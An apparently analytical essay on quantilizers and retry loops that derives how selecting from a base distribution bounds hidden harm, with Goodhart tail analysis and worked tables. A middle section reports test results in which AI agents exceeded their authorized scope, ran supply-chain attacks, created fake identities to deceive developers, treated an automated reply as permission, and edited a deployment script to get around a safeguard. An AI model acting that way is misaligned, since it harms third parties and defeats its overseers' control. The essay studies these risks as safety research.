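### The proof

Let Q(y) be the probability that a quantilizer with fraction q returns the output y. Its expected hidden harm is the sum of Q(y)c(y) over all outputs. Q(y) is never more than P(y)/q, and c(y) is never negative, so putting P(y)/q in place of Q(y) cannot lower the sum:

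Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ Σ P(y)c(y)/q = (base harm)/q

This is Taylor's guarantee.

The retry loop returns a passing output with probability P(y)/α and never returns a failing one, so the same steps limit its expected harm to the base harm divided by α. The exact value is just as easy to find:

expected harm of the returned output = (1/α) × Σ P(y)c(y), adding up passing outputs only

This sum is the part of the base harm that comes from passing outputs. The bound also includes the harm of failing outputs, which the loop never returns. The bound is exact when every harmful output passes, as in the speed-up example, where the tampered program passes at any threshold.

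The bound can be much higher than the actual expected harm. Suppose that one draw in 100,000 is a program that deletes a file the programmer needs and then crashes, and that it also has a hidden harm of 1. The base harm rises from 1 to 11 in a million, and the bound for a 2x threshold rises from about 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. But a program that crashes fails the check, so the loop still returns a harmful program only once in 101 runs. If passing were unrelated to harm, the expected harm would equal the base harm however small α was.

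The proof uses only the check's pass rate, α. The bound therefore holds for unit tests with large gaps, for a judge model that scores flattering outputs too highly, and even for a check that an adversary designed to accept the most harmful outputs. With a pass rate of 0.02, none of these checks can raise expected harm above 50 times the base level. Neither can a noisy check, because its density ratio is also at most 1/α. The bound limits only the average harm over many runs, so any single run may still return the worst output in the pass region.

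### Why the quantilizer gets the highest score

Taylor also proved a converse. Among all the rules with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected score.

The guarantee has to cover every cost function, since nobody knows what the hidden harm is. Suppose a distribution S returns some output y* with a probability above P(y*)/q. If the cost is 1 for y* and 0 for every other output, the expected cost is P(y*) under P and more than 1/q times that under S, so S breaks the guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds only for distributions that return each output y with a probability of at most P(y)/q.

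The quantilizer is the distribution with the highest expected score under the cap. It gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next, and continues until the total reaches 1.

A retry loop that compares a reliable score with a threshold has the same distribution as a quantilizer with q = α, so it is also optimal. A loop with extra conditions, such as the 20-line limit, keeps the guarantee for its own α but may have a lower expected score than the quantilizer with the same fraction. A loop with a noisy timer may also have a lower expected score, because it sometimes accepts a slower program and rejects a faster one.

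Other rules that look cautious can break the guarantee badly. For example, an agent might return an ordinary draw from P three times in four and the highest-scoring output otherwise. In the speed-up example, its KL divergence from P is about 2.9, lower than the 3.9 of a retry loop with a pass rate of 0.02. But it returns the tampered program in a quarter of its runs, compared with once in 20,000 for the loop.

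Carey points out a more extreme version of the problem in several published methods, which choose actions by a weighted sum of reward and closeness to human behaviour. When actions vary continuously, as the force on a robot's joint does, any exact action has zero probability under P, so there is no limit on the loss of an agent that settles on one.

### Counting the rejected draws

The bound also follows from adding up the harm of all the draws, whether or not the loop returns them. Let N be the number of draws in a run. Draw k takes place only if the first k − 1 draws all fail. Since draw k is independent of those earlier draws, its expected harm is the base harm whenever it takes place. It therefore adds Pr(N ≥ k) × (base harm) to the expected total. Over all k, the probabilities Pr(N ≥ k) add up to the mean of N, so

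expected harm of all draws = (mean number of draws) × (base harm) = (base harm)/α

This is a case of Wald's identity, which holds for any stopping rule that uses only the draws made so far, as long as the mean number of draws is finite. The total harm is the harm of the returned output plus the harm of the rejected draws. No draw has negative harm, so the harm of the returned output can't exceed the total.

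The first equation also covers the loop that lowered its threshold after every 100 failures, because the loop's stopping rule depended only on the draws already made.

Rejecting an output prevents its harm only if the harm comes from using it later, and many checks have to run the output first. A script can't time a program without executing it, so the program that deletes a file does so before the check can reject it. A loop with a 2x threshold executes about 9,900 programs on average, so it causes about one deletion for every ten runs. The harm done is then the total over all the programs executed, and the bound becomes an equality. A check that rejected every harmful program would keep the loop from returning one but wouldn't prevent these deletions.

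The same applies to AI agents, whose attempts consist of actions. OpenAI describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had agents try to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag" that proved success. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI also gave the agents live internet access to download tools. OpenAI counts 19 events, apparently cases of agents going beyond what AISI meant to authorize. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. A program that reran such an agent until it found the flag would discard the failed attempts, but it couldn't undo what the agent had done on the internet during them.

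### Retries that learn from failure

Both proofs assume that each draw comes from the same P, independently of the earlier ones. Coding tools that show a model its error messages break this assumption, as do agents that keep notes between attempts. Even then, the expected harm of the returned output is at most Pr(N ≥ 1)b₁ + Pr(N ≥ 2)b₂ + Pr(N ≥ 3)b₃ and so on, where bₖ is the expected harm of draw k in the runs that reach it. When no bₖ exceeds some value b, this sum is at most b times the mean number of draws. But failures may raise bₖ. Suppose the speed-up model behaves as before for ten attempts and then, after seeing ten failures, starts tampering with the timer once in 1,000 attempts. With a 2x threshold, nearly every run gets past the tenth attempt, and from then on a tampered program is ten times as likely to appear as an honest one that passes. The loop therefore returns a tampered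 program in about ten of every eleven runs. Someone who measured the base harm on first attempts would have expected one in every 101.

### Hidden benefits

The bound also assumes that the score leaves out only harm. Carey considers scores that may also leave out benefits, so that an action's hidden reward can be positive or negative. The agent knows only that the average hidden reward under P is at least −k. Carey finds that the rule with the best guaranteed performance depends on how large or small the hidden reward can be.

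| Range of the hidden reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most B, with no lower limit | A quantilizer | Its expected score − k/q − B(1 − q)/q |
| At least −L, with no upper limit | A maximizer or an imitator of P, whichever has the better guarantee | Highest score − L for the maximizer, average score under P − k for the imitator |
| No limit in either direction | An imitator of P | Average score under P − k |

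Taylor's setting is the first row with B equal to 0, where k is a limit on the base harm. The formula then helps to choose q. Suppose the speed-up programmer measures harm in the same units as the score and sets the harm of a tampered program at 2,000, so that k is 0.002. A q of 0.1 has a cut-off of 1.2x, so it guarantees at least 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.18. A q of 0.01 gives a better guarantee of at least 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A q of 0.0001 raises the cut-off to 2x, but the possible loss grows to 20.

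When B is above zero, benefits can cancel out harm in the average. Suppose half the outputs have a hidden reward of 10 and the other half have −10. The average is zero, so k is zero and P looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 returns only harmful outputs and loses 10 every time, which is exactly the loss Carey's formula gives.

The second row of the table covers the case where harm is limited but benefits are not. The worst case for a quantilizer is that every output in its top fraction has a hidden reward of −L, while large benefits elsewhere keep the average acceptable. A maximizer can't lose more than L either, and its score is at least as high, so quantilizing has no advantage. Carey's theorem as printed is too strong because it implies that no rule can have a better guarantee than either the imitator or the maximizer, even the worse of the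 two. The proof supports only the weaker claim in the table, that no rule has a better guarantee than the better of the two.

If there is no limit on how much harm or good an action can do, any rule that differs from P can have an arbitrarily large expected loss. Such a rule must take some action more often than P does and another less often. The first might do enormous harm, and the second might do enough good to balance it under P. A retry loop differs from P in this way because it never returns a failing output. For example, some of the programs that fail the speed test might have fixed a serious security flaw.

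If c counts harm without subtracting benefits, the expected harm after selection is still at most 1/α times the base harm. But the base harm isn't necessarily low just because ordinary outputs do well on balance. MIRI gives a related warning from Taylor's paper, which shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Carey's experiments

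Carey tested quantilization in three simulated environments, including the hopping robot. Each had a flawed score and a separate measure of what the designer wanted. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recorded human attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that learned by trial and error to raise the flawed score.

| Environment | Recordings | Flawed score | What the designer wanted | What the reinforcement learner did |
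|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers outperformed the reinforcement learner on the true measure in all three tasks, but their results were mixed compared with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q did not do substantially better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which overstates the results if imitation counts as a baseline.

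The theory had pointed to Video Pinball instead, the only one of the three games with a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorems don't cover: the quantilizers had a sample of human attempts instead of the full base distribution, and the trained networks only approximated the distribution they were meant to copy. Small samples probably made both errors worse, since the top 1 per cent of 380 recordings is about four.

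The good result in Hopper may have had a cause unrelated to the bound. People who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so ranking by lean selected better recordings to imitate. A retry loop samples from P itself, which avoids the error introduced by training a network on a few examples. But it would still depend on the score being a reasonable guide among ordinary attempts.

### Choosing a safe base

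A limit of 50 times the base harm is reassuring only if the base harm is tiny, so a quantilizer with a carelessly chosen P can satisfy the bound and still behave dangerously. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers quantilizers whose base distribution gives every available outcome the same probability. It proves that if one set of outcomes contains several rearranged copies of another, then under most possible ways of scoring outcomes the quantilizer is at least as likely to choose from the larger set. Gaining power or avoiding being switched off usually keeps more outcomes within reach, so a quantilizer with this base tends to favour those actions. The cap on each outcome still holds, but a uniform distribution gives no reason to think that ordinary draws from it are safe.

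A language model looks like a better candidate because it learns from human writing. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers prompting such a model to describe how a good person would carry out a task. One difficulty is that the model may imitate someone who only believes he is good. Another is that a single draw is about as capable as an ordinary good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under P.

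Asking the model to play an extremely capable person makes both success and bad outcomes more likely. Jermyn imagines the model playing a biologist whose very useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Selecting from many draws adds another danger, because the selected output may come from something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

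Jermyn also objects to the number of draws required. A q of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,000 draws but narrows the options only as much as halving them about ten times. He suspects that training a larger model for longer would gain more.

One commenter accepts the trade-off but disputes the comparison, arguing that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a bigger worry than the harm that filtering adds, and suggests that training a second model on the filtered outputs might reduce the cost. This answers Jermyn's doubt about the value of quantilizers, but it assumes that the base distribution is safe.

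Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that what counts as "pretty good" research gradually improves. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but he wasn't much comforted, because a gradual path could also lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

Taylor's paper describes a possible way around the trade-off, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. It requires low impact only in a restricted domain, so the agent can still have a large effect elsewhere. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement came from, since the algorithm appeared to be the same. The proof of the bound does apply separately to each kind of harm. For example, a base that rarely damages computers protects against that damage even if it is risky in other ways.

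Carey's first theorem puts an upper limit on hidden *reward* but not on hidden cost, and its proof needs only a finite base harm. A third comment reverses this condition by claiming that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. The comment does identify a practical problem, because if one output in a billion could do unlimited damage, no realistic number of test draws would show that the base harm is small.

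### Measured rates of harmful actions

Tests of recent AI agents give some idea of what the base harm can be. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested three OpenAI models in simulations for supply-chain attacks (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

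Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify the scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack.

These rates come from unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI's own simulation of work with Codex, its coding agent, produced a much lower rate. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service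 credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard.

The table treats each attack or flag as a harm of 1 and assumes at most one flag per task. The pass rates are hypothetical.

| Model and test | Rate per run | Limit at a pass rate of 0.5 | Limit at 0.1 | Limit at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, AISI | 29.2% | 58% | No limit | No limit |
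| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | 6.3% | 13% | 63% | No limit |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex tasks | 0.06% | 0.13% | 0.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex tasks | 0.13% | 0.27% | 1.3% | 7% |

"No limit" means that the calculated bound is above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. For Astra in AISI's simulation, this happens at any pass rate below 29.2 per cent. Real harm may be lower if the harmful runs usually fail the check, but the bound can't show that. When the attempts are real actions, the sum over all draws is still meaningful above 1, because it is the expected number of attacks for each result returned. At a pass rate of 10 per cent, the loop makes ten attempts on average and completes about three attacks before it returns a result.

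The two tests also rank the models differently. Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's in AISI's simulation and about half of Sol's on the Codex tasks. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. The base harm therefore depends on the prompt, tools and surroundings as well as the model, and a low rate on office work is weak evidence of a low rate on a security task. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use.

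GPT-5.5's figure of zero also needs caution because, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it comes from a smaller set of tests. If n independent runs show no harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95 per cent confidence level. To keep the limit at 1 per cent with a pass rate of 0.02, the base rate must be at most 1 in 5,000. Showing this takes about 15,000 runs with no harm, all under the conditions in which the loop will operate.

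## How a stricter check weakens the bound

The limit on expected harm is inversely proportional to the pass rate. If a stricter check cuts the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.002, showing the same limit of 1 per cent takes about 150,000 harmless runs instead of 15,000.

### Where the bound becomes empty

If a harm either happens or doesn't, such as tampering with the timer, and has probability b in one draw from the base distribution P, then a retry loop with pass rate α returns a harmful output with probability at most b/α. Halving α doubles this bound. Once α is b or lower, the bound is at least 1, so it no longer limits the probability of harm. If the harm instead varies in size up to a maximum H, the bound on expected harm becomes uninformative once α is no larger than the expected harm of one draw from P divided by H.

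The bound stops being useful well before that point. A programmer who will tolerate a 1 per cent risk needs a pass rate at least 100 times b, the harm's base probability. If b is one in a million, the pass rate must be at least one in 10,000.

For rare harms, limits based on KL divergence are much looser than b/α and stop being useful at much higher pass rates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit how far selection can change a scorer's average error. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the same inequality limits its probability to b + √(log(1/α)/2). This exceeds 1 at any pass rate below about 0.135, however rare the harm is under P.

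### The speed-up example at four thresholds

The next table applies the bound to the slow program, using the same made-up frequencies. The last column also counts the programs that delete a file and then crash, which raise the base harm from 1 to 11 in a million.

| Threshold | Pass rate | Average draws | Accepted programs that tamper | Bound with file deletion included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.011% |
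| 2x | 101 in a million | 9,900 | 1% | 11% |
| 4x | 2 in a million | 500,000 | 50% | No limit |
| 8x | 1.01 in a million | 990,000 | 99% | No limit |

At 4x the bound in the last column is empty, although half of the accepted programs are still honest.

The risk rises because honest passes become rarer while tampering stays equally common. If a program passes honestly with probability h and by tampering with probability e, the tampered share of accepted programs is e/(e + h). As the threshold rises from 1.2x to 8x, e stays at one in a million while h falls by a factor of ten million, equalling e at 4x.

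A pass rate that hardly falls as the threshold rises is a warning sign that something other than honest work may be passing. Raising the threshold from 4x to 8x makes passing honest programs 100 times rarer, but the average number of draws less than doubles, because a tampered program turns up about once in a million draws and ends the run.

A check can also become stricter in a way that removes the exploit. Suppose the programmer times each program again on a separate machine, where the tampering has no effect. At the 2x threshold, the pass rate falls from 101 to 100 in a million, and the risk of getting a tampered program falls to zero. The bound still gets very slightly weaker, because the pass rate fell while the base harm stayed the same.

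### The highest possible threshold

When P has finitely many possible outputs, raising the threshold to the highest score shrinks the pass region to the outputs with that score, called the argmax set. The loop then returns each output y in this set with probability P(y) divided by the set's total probability under P.

In this limit the loop returns what a maximizer restricted to P's possible outputs would return, with ties broken in proportion to P. For a language model, this restriction may exclude little text, because Wahi points out that a standard model gives every allowed sequence of tokens some positive probability unless its settings rule some out. The best-scoring text is therefore a possible output, though a real program may never draw it.

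Such texts can be very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for token sequences that score highly on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human ratings. The best sequence found had a probability of about one in 10⁵⁸² under the chat model Llama 2. A retry loop that accepted only this sequence would theoretically behave like a maximizer, but it would never finish in practice.

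Wahi has a small example in which the whole path to the limit is visible. It has five possible outputs, each with a base probability, a score and a true reward. The two highest-scoring outputs are rare and poor. Wahi applies other selection methods to these numbers, but a retry loop is just as easy to work out:

| Lowest score accepted | Pass rate | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every output) | 1 | 0.31 |
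| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

A moderate threshold more than doubles the true reward. The highest threshold accepts only the top-scoring output, whose true reward is lower than that of an average unselected draw.

Wahi's second scoring rule gives the top score to a worthless output that makes up half of all draws. A loop with the highest threshold then has a pass rate of 0.5 and returns a worthless output every time. The density ratio is only 2, so the bound limits harm to twice the base harm, but half of the base draws were already worthless. A loop can therefore reach the argmax limit without a low pass rate.

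### Checks that few outputs can pass

With a pass/fail check, every accepted output has the top score, so the loop is always at the argmax limit. This alone doesn't make the loop dangerous. If nine in ten outputs pass, the loop samples from a distribution close to P, and its expected harm is at most 1.11 times the base harm.

The danger comes from a low pass rate, which a pass/fail check can have even if no one raises a threshold. Suppose unit tests check a difficult function that the model writes correctly once in 100,000 attempts. The density ratio is then about 100,000, as it would be with an extreme score threshold. A programmer could lower a required speedup from 4x to 2x, but because unit tests have no such setting, the programmer would have to drop some of the tests, split the task into easier parts, or change the distribution the attempts come from.

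A new prompt or a stronger model can raise the pass rate, but the bound then refers to the base harm of the new distribution. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge model approved the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because it included vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. In a retry loop with that judge, the density ratio would fall from 4.3 to 1.25. The bound would look more than three times as strong, although the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.

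### Why the hardest tasks carry most of the risk

A program that handles many tasks with the same check has a different pass rate for each. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 have a pass rate of 0.5 and the remaining one has a pass rate of 0.00001. The average density ratio is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100,000 ≈ 1,002

and the hard task accounts for 1,000 of it. The average pass rate hides this completely. It is about 0.495, which would suggest a density ratio of about 2.

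If the base chance of a harmful output is one in a million on every task, the bound is 2 in a million for an easy task and 1 in 10 for a hard one. For 1,000 hard tasks and 99,000 easy ones, the bound allows about 100 harmful outputs from the hard tasks and 0.2 from the easy ones. An audit of 50 finished tasks chosen at random would contain no hard tasks about three times in five.

A small pilot won't reveal the problem either. If someone draws 100 outputs for a hard task, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none will pass, and they can't tell a pass rate of 0.00001 from zero. The length of the runs is more informative, unless the programmer limits the number of attempts. The mean number of draws equals the density ratio, so the hard tasks use 99.8 per cent of all draws, and the computing bill will show which tasks they are.

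A quantilizer with q at 0.5 has a density ratio of at most 2 on every task. Because of this limit, it returns a failing output about 49,999 times in 50,000 on the hard task. The retry loop samples until an output passes, so it selects most strongly on the tasks the model is worst at. The base harm may also be higher on those tasks, for example if a model is more likely to cheat on a problem it can't solve, which would concentrate the risk further.

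### Scores with random error

The tampered program passes at every threshold, but many scoring errors are small. A judge model might often rate an answer slightly too high and only rarely far too high. The effect of raising the threshold then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) write the score as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is an error independent of V. They ask how the average V among outputs scoring at least t changes as t rises. Their example is a plan to keep an AI-generated research proposal that people rate highly. Kwa and colleagues, whose paper grew out of this post, note that the selection rule could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. A retry loop follows the same rule when it accepts the first output that scores at least t.

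If V and X both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the average true value at a score of u is

E(V | U = u) = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When true value and error have equal variance, on average half of any score is true value and half is error. An output that passes scores at least t, so its average true value is at least t/2. This average keeps rising as t rises, as long as the programmer can make enough draws to find an output that passes.

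Suppose the score is exactly right for 9,999 outputs in 10,000. The remaining one has an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. This power law makes very large errors rare but not extremely rare. The table compares this kind of error with the normal error, which has a standard deviation of 1. V has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Threshold | Pass rate, normal error | Average true value | Pass rate, rare power-law error | Average true value |
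|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.079 | 1.3 | 0.023 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 1.8 | 0.0014 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.0023 | 2.2 | 0.00004 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 2.7 | 0.000005 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Under 1 in a trillion | 5.1 | 0.000001 | 0.2 |

The score that is nearly always right selects better outputs up to a threshold of 4. At 5, about 94 per cent of the outputs that pass have a scoring error, and the average true value falls sharply. As the threshold rises further, that average approaches zero, the average for an unselected draw.

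Comparing an output whose true value is 1 with one whose true value is 0 shows why. To pass a threshold of 10, the first needs an error of at least 9 and the second an error of at least 10. If errors are normal, an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one of at least 10, so selection strongly favours the better output. If errors follow a power law, it is only 1.23 times as likely, so selection hardly distinguishes between the two outputs.

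Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general, for an error independent of the true value and a true value with a finite average:

- The average true value grows without limit if the true value has no upper bound and the error has a *light tail*. In this theorem, that means the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of an error above t, goes to zero as t rises. Normal errors meet the condition.
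- The average true value returns to its level under P if the error has a *heavy tail* and large true values are much rarer than large errors. The theorem requires the error to be "subexponential": when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it. It also requires the probability of a true value above t to fall faster than the probability of an error above t, by more than a factor of t.

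They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader of the original post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely, and that for a model able to do almost anything, a result no better than the base could itself be a disaster.

Even a very accurate score may not be accurate enough for strict selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies what happens when a flawed measure is used to select a top fraction. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal within that fraction falls very slowly as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors, it can become negative. To select the top 1 per cent safely, the measure needs an overall correlation of 0.99995 with the goal, which corresponds to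 an error whose standard deviation is about one hundredth of the goal's.

### When errors and harm go together

If the error is independent of an output's true value, selection may not improve the average output, but it can't make it worse than an unselected draw. For any fixed error x, an output passes if its true value is at least t − x, and this condition can't lower the average. The speed-up loop does much worse than P at 8x because its errors aren't independent of harm, since the tampered programs have the most inflated readings.

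Independence was also the main point of dispute in the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post. One reader expected ratings to become unreliable as a measure of quality in unfamiliar cases. The reader argued that an expert who judges ordinary proposals well may be helpless against extremely clever manipulation, and saw no reason to treat such errors as random noise. Thomas and Kwa also list independence among the assumptions that don't hold in real life.

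Dependent errors can make accepted outputs very bad, even when the errors average to zero for every true value. Suppose outputs worth zero or more are scored correctly, while an output worth −v scores either v² or −(v² + 2v), with equal probability. An output worth −3, for example, scores either 9 or −15. If true values follow a symmetrical distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides, a threshold of 9 accepts about one output in 80, and more than 99 per cent of those are worth −3 or less. As the threshold rises, the average true value of accepted outputs falls without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a worse case, in which this happens even though the errors have the same small variance at every true value.

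Making some errors smaller can also hurt. Kwa and colleagues start with a normal true value with variance 1 and an independent normal error with variance 4. With these distributions, raising the threshold keeps improving the accepted outputs. They then remove the error from every output whose true value is outside the range from −1 to 1. Outputs within the range now supply nearly all the high scores, because an output with a true value above 1 no longer has any error to raise its score. As the threshold rises, the average true value of accepted outputs approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. This is because, within the range, the chance that an output with true value V passes a threshold t grows roughly as e^(tV/4), so selection favors true values near the upper edge. Their main point still holds, since the average true value no longer grows without limit.

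*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and reports that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error both have light tails. Both have light tails in the example above, where improvement would be unlimited under independence, but dependence prevents any improvement beyond 1. The paper must therefore assume conditions that exclude such cases, or measure the effect differently. For heavy-tailed errors, it also gives an example in which stronger selection eventually makes things worse.

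Measurements of real scorers are limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked approximately normal in most samples, but the result was ambiguous when the larger model scored random tokens. This suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. The sample closest to ordinary use had 16,000 texts written by a chat model, too few to show what happens at one in a million, where a loop with a strict threshold would operate. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that strong selection by a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are dependent.

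A weaker guarantee still holds under dependence. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points to a later theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses the chi-squared divergence to bound the gap between a score and the true reward. For a retry loop, this divergence is 1/α − 1. If the error has standard deviation σ under P, selection can change the average error by at most σ√(1/α − 1).

This limit applies whether the error hides harm or benefit, and it grows only with the square root of 1/α. For the tampered program at 2x, it gives about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent from the ordinary bound. The limit requires the error to have a finite standard deviation, which the power-law error in the table doesn't have.

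### Quantilizers and maximizers with limited output

Some critics doubt that the quantilizer's fraction offers any special protection. One argument is that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as a perfect maximizer that can choose only strategies described in n bits. Such a limit on an AI's output is an old safety proposal that MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilization fails too.

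The first half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the limited maximizer. Suppose the base distribution favours short descriptions, so that each n-bit strategy has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, where c is a modest constant. The best n-bit strategy then has enough probability to fill the top fraction of a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ unless better strategies take its place, so the quantilizer returns something at least as good.

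The second half shows the reverse, that a maximizer with slightly more than n bits can name a strategy as good as those the quantilizer chooses from. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a numbered list of samples from the base distribution. About one sample in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such sample almost certainly appears within the first 10 × 2ⁿ. The maximizer can name that sample by its position on the list, which takes n bits plus three or four more to write down.

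A retry loop fits this description well. With a pass rate of 2⁻ⁿ, the loop stops after about 2ⁿ draws, and recording which draw passed takes about n bits. In the speed-up example, that is about 13 bits at 2x and 19 bits at 4x.

But the equivalence is about scores, and the harm bound requires a cap on how often the agent returns each output. Suppose the limited maximizer gets a new list of 2¹³ (8,192) programs drawn from P for each run. In 0.8 per cent of runs, the list includes a tampered program, which the maximizer returns. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻¹³ returns a tampered program equally often, so the protection is the same. If the list is instead fixed in advance and happens to include a tampered program, the maximizer returns that program in every run. Nothing then limits its density ratio, even though it still has only 13 bits of output.

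The choice of description matters for the same reason. "Make the timer report zero" is a short instruction, so a maximizer limited to short descriptions may well be able to choose it, even if the model writes such a program only once in a million attempts. The argument excludes this case through the assumption that short strategies are common in the base distribution. That assumption may not hold for a language model trained on human writing.

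The constant c can also weaken the bound substantially. Ten extra bits add little to a long description, but they divide q by 1,024. A 1 per cent limit on the risk of harm would then rise above 100 per cent and no longer constrain the risk.

In the discussion of the argument, one reader compared two base distributions for a robot that has to make coffee. If the base consists of random motor commands, nearly every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer needs an extremely small q to get any coffee, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful for almost any harm. If the base imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a q of 0.25 is enough to get coffee every time, and the quantilizer's expected harm is at most four times theirs. A maximizer with two bits of output could get coffee nearly as often by choosing among four of these human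 attempts.

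## What the accepted outputs contain

A limit such as four times the base harm describes the worst case, in which every harmful output passes the check. The actual harm depends on how often harmful outputs pass compared with harmless ones.

### The odds of a bad output

Call an output bad if it has some flaw that matters to the user, such as a hidden harm or a wrong answer, and good if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an accepted output is bad:

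odds of bad after passing = [P(bad) / P(good)] × [P(pass given bad) / P(pass given good)]

The first fraction is the *base odds*, the odds that a single unselected draw is bad. The second can be called the *pass ratio*. In the speed-up example with a 2x threshold, every tampered program passes but only one honest program in 10,000 does. The pass ratio is therefore 10,000, so base odds of one to a million become odds of one to 100 among accepted programs.

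The same rule shows that the bound can be far higher than the actual risk. If b is the probability of a bad output in one draw and α is the pass rate, the probability that an accepted output is bad is b/α multiplied by the probability that a bad output passes. If one bad output in 1,000 passes, the risk is a thousandth of the bound.

### More attempts, more false positives

Neither fraction in the formula depends on the number of draws, so on a single task, more retries do not change the odds that an accepted output is a false positive. But across a set of tasks, the share of false positives among accepted outputs rises with the number of attempts, because the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard.

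Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation for two kinds of task, using numbers from the language model Llama 3.1 8B and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A single draw is correct with probability 0.87 on the easy tasks, which make up 58 per cent of the set, and with probability 0.13 on the hard ones. The unit tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the pass ratio is 0.25 for both kinds of task.

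On an easy task, 13 per cent of all generated programs are wrong, compared with 3.6 per cent of accepted ones. On a hard task, the figures are 87 per cent and 63 per cent. The error rates for accepted programs are the same at every attempt, but the mix of easy and hard tasks changes, as the table shows.

| Attempt | Tasks that reach this attempt | Hard tasks among them | Programs accepted at this attempt that are wrong |
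|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | Over 99% | 62% |

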